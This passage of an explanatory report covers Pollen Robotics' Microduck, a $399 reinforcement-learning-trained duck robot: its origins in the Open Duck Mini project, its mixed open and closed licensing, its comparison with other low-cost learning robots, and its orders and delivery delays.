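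The miniature version is Open Duck Mini. Ecosyste.ms' *Open_Duck_Mini*, an entry in an index of open software, lists the project's code repository as created in May 2024 and owned by apirrone, the developer who later published Microduck policies. Hackaday's *Disney’s Bipedal, BDX-Series Droid Gets The DIY Treatment* (2025) names Antoine Pirrone and Grégoire Passault as the builders of the second version. Their robot is a little over 40 cm tall and uses ordinary hobby servos, one motion sensor and a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small and cheap computer. By April 2025 it could waddle and stay upright after a moderate shove. A reader who had built one commented that the Pi ran its MuJoCo-trained policy without much trouble.

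Both builders are connected to Microduck. Pollen's launch post lists an "Antoine", without a surname, on the robot's core team, and the shipped policies came from an earlier software project by apirrone. Passault co-wrote the friction study behind BAM, the motor model in Microduck's simulated twin.

Like Open Duck Mini, Microduck is shaped like a duck, is trained in MuJoCo, runs its policy on a cheap onboard computer, and costs around $400. But it is much shorter, has a beak that grasps, and comes assembled. In its launch post, Pollen Robotics doesn't mention the older project and explains that the duck character grew out of the robot's proportions, beak and gait. That explanation is incomplete if a member of the team had been building ducks since 2024.

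### Pollen Robotics before Microduck

Former Inria researchers founded Pollen Robotics in Bordeaux in 2016. The company worked with Hugging Face on open software for Reachy 2, a humanoid, before Hugging Face bought it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Pollen's robots ran open-source software and potentially let users modify the physical design. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief scientist, said Pollen appealed to him partly because he wanted robots to be open source. When it announced the purchase, Hugging Face said Pollen's team had spent nine years building open-source robots and hardware.

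Reachy Mini followed a few months later. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini* describes it as a kit in early development, which the company offered without warranties to get feedback. The version that needs a separate computer now costs $399, and the one that works by itself costs $499. People had received more than 10,000 by the time Pollen presented Microduck, so the company already had some experience making small robots in quantity. A two-legged robot is a harder product, though, because it has to withstand falls that a desktop robot doesn't.

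### What is open and what is closed

Pollen describes Microduck as an "open-source biped" on its product page, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called it an open-source robot. But in its press kit, the company asks journalists not to describe it as open-source hardware. The licensing terms differ from one part of the robot to another.

| Part | Terms | What they mean |
|---|---|---|
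| Robot software, simulation code and training code | Apache 2.0 | Anyone may use, change, share or sell the code, provided they keep the licence and notices |
| 3D model files | A non-commercial licence | People may use them, but not for business |
| Mechanical and electronic designs | Closed | Nobody outside the company has the files needed to build the robot |

The 3D models are different from the mechanical designs. A 3D model may give only the outer shape of a part, which is enough to draw the robot on a screen. A manufacturer also needs the materials, the tolerances (how far each dimension may vary), the wiring and the circuit boards. According to Popa, a Pollen representative said the company has no plans to open the hardware, and Reachy Mini also combines open software with closed hardware.

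An owner can change nearly everything the robot does. According to Gear Live's *Hugging Face’s $399 Microduck Ships With Its Training Code on GitHub* (2026), the code includes the programs that run the control loop, radios, camera and depth sensor, and an update system that can restore an earlier version. Santiago Pavon of Pollen told reporters that the company is still working on giving the robot purpose and autonomy and expects the community to contribute. The wish list includes voice recognition, navigation and better grasping.

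Open code lets anyone check what Pollen's own software does with the camera and microphone. It gives less protection against third-party apps, which can use both once the owner installs them.

Owners can make some repairs themselves. The battery and servos are standard products, and Pollen Robotics advertises its developer pack for repair as well as experiments. The pack contains three motors, five motor cables, a screwdriver and spare screws, but no circuit boards or body parts. An owner might be able to print a replacement for a cracked shell from a 3D model, but would depend on Pollen to replace a burnt-out main board.

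Copying the robot is much harder. A group could design its own duck with the same servos and run Pollen's software on it, and the Apache 2.0 license would let them sell the result. But they would have to measure the masses of their duck's parts, correct the simulated twin to match, and probably retrain every policy.

This matters more because Hugging Face may be sold. At the launch, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, while Business Insider said the two sides had not finalized a deal. A new owner could not withdraw the Apache licence from code that Pollen has already released, since the licence is irrevocable. But it could stop making spare parts, and anyone else would find it difficult to make them because the designs are closed.

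### Is it the first affordable robot of its kind?

Microduck is not literally the first affordable AI robot that people can teach by reinforcement learning, although Delangue described it that way to Fried. Open Duck Mini was walking with a policy trained in simulation more than a year earlier, and its parts cost about the same.

Several other projects are aimed at the same buyers. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot for researchers who have only worked in simulation. *OpenLCH* is a small humanoid trained with PPO, the algorithm used for Microduck. *Q8bot Quadruped* (EricYufengWu) gives the plans for a phone-sized robot that trots and jumps, although the project's description doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

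| Robot | Cost | Assembly | Hardware designs | Evidence that learned movement works on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microduck | $399 | None | Closed | Company videos and a stage demonstration with several falls |
| Open Duck Mini v2 | About $400 in parts | Print and build | Open | Videos of walking and of recovery from shoves |
| Open Ant | About $2,200 in parts | Print and build, no soldering | Open | Published experiments |
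| OpenLCH | "Ultra-low-cost", according to its developers | Build | Not stated | Transfer still under way |
| Q8bot | $300 to $400 in parts | Build | Open | None described |

Much of Microduck's advantage is that it comes factory-built (see the assembly column). MakerWorld's *Open Duck Mini V2* estimates 52.8 hours of 3D printing, in six batches, before assembly can start. The builder also has to buy and wire the battery cells, a charging circuit and a voltage regulator. If the robot then falls over, a beginner has to work out whether the cause is a badly trained policy, a loose cable or a servo mounted a few degrees off. Loose cables and misaligned servos are less likely in a factory-built robot, and owners can compare theirs with others that have the same hardware.

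The Open Ant has the best evidence. It can learn to walk from scratch on the real machine in about an hour, which Pollen doesn't offer for Microduck. Lupu and colleagues got this result with two very different learning algorithms and showed separately that policies trained in simulation also transfer to the robot.

The reward depends on the robot's position *p*, which a camera tracks from overhead:

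reward = (*p* now − *p* one step earlier) · *u*,

where *u* is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the robot should go. The dot means that only movement along the arrow counts. If the robot moves 1 cm straight along it, the reward is 0.01. If it moves 1 cm at 60 degrees to the arrow, the reward is half as much. When the robot leaves a circle on the floor, the arrow turns to point back at the centre, so nobody has to pick the robot up and return it to the start. Power comes from a wall socket through a cable, which means that training doesn't stop for a flat battery.

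All this is much easier with a stable four-legged body on a cable than it would be for Microduck. The price is also an obstacle. A "Lite" version uses motors with plastic gears, which lowers the cost of the parts to about $500, not counting the printed ones. Lupu and colleagues warn that these motors wear out and overheat more easily. Microduck's small servos also have plastic gears, and Pollen appears to have published no heat tests for them.

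Delangue could defend the narrower claim that, of these five robots, Microduck is the only one a buyer can take out of a box, play with straight away and then retrain with the maker's own tools. This is a useful first for a school or a family, and it has more to do with manufacturing than reinforcement learning.

The introductory price excludes some costs. In the European Union the robot costs €340 before taxes and shipping. Roller skating, one of the advertised moves, requires the $39 accessory pack, which also contains a ball and a laser pointer. The robot, this pack and the $119 developer pack cost $557 in total. Renting a computer for training adds a few dollars per skill. Organizations ordering ten or more robots, perhaps for a classroom, can ask Pollen Robotics for its bulk price.

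### Orders and deliveries

Wolf announced that orders had passed $1 million in about the first six hours and $2.6 million in the first 24. At $399 each, $2.6 million would buy about 6,500 robots, or somewhat fewer if the figure includes accessories. Reachy Mini took about a year to pass 10,000 units.

Delangue said that 50,000 sales "would be a great success" and would bring in about $20 million. He expected Microduck to outsell the best-selling robots so far, which he put at around 20,000 units. He must have excluded robot vacuum cleaners, which sell in the millions. The first day's orders were about an eighth of the 50,000, but they are weak evidence of later sales because the people who order within hours of a launch are the easiest to convince.

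By 3 September, one week after the launch, Pollen Robotics no longer guaranteed delivery before Christmas for new orders. Its order page gave an estimate of four to six months, with robots shipping in order of purchase. Someone who ordered that day could expect a Microduck between early January and early March 2027. The original target may still hold for the earliest buyers. In its store, the company suggests Reachy Mini to customers who can't wait, since that robot "ships before Christmas".

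As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a customer receiving a Microduck and no independent review of one. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the robot's battery life, noise, gear wear or how often it falls on carpet.

An independent test of Pollen's previous robot suggests what such a review might find. In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling had to give the robot internet access to get it working, which seemed to be a bug, since it is supposed to process everything locally by default. Some apps and controls also had problems, depending on the computer and the network. Because the software was open, Geerling could still log in to the robot directly without an internet connection and could have replaced its operating system.
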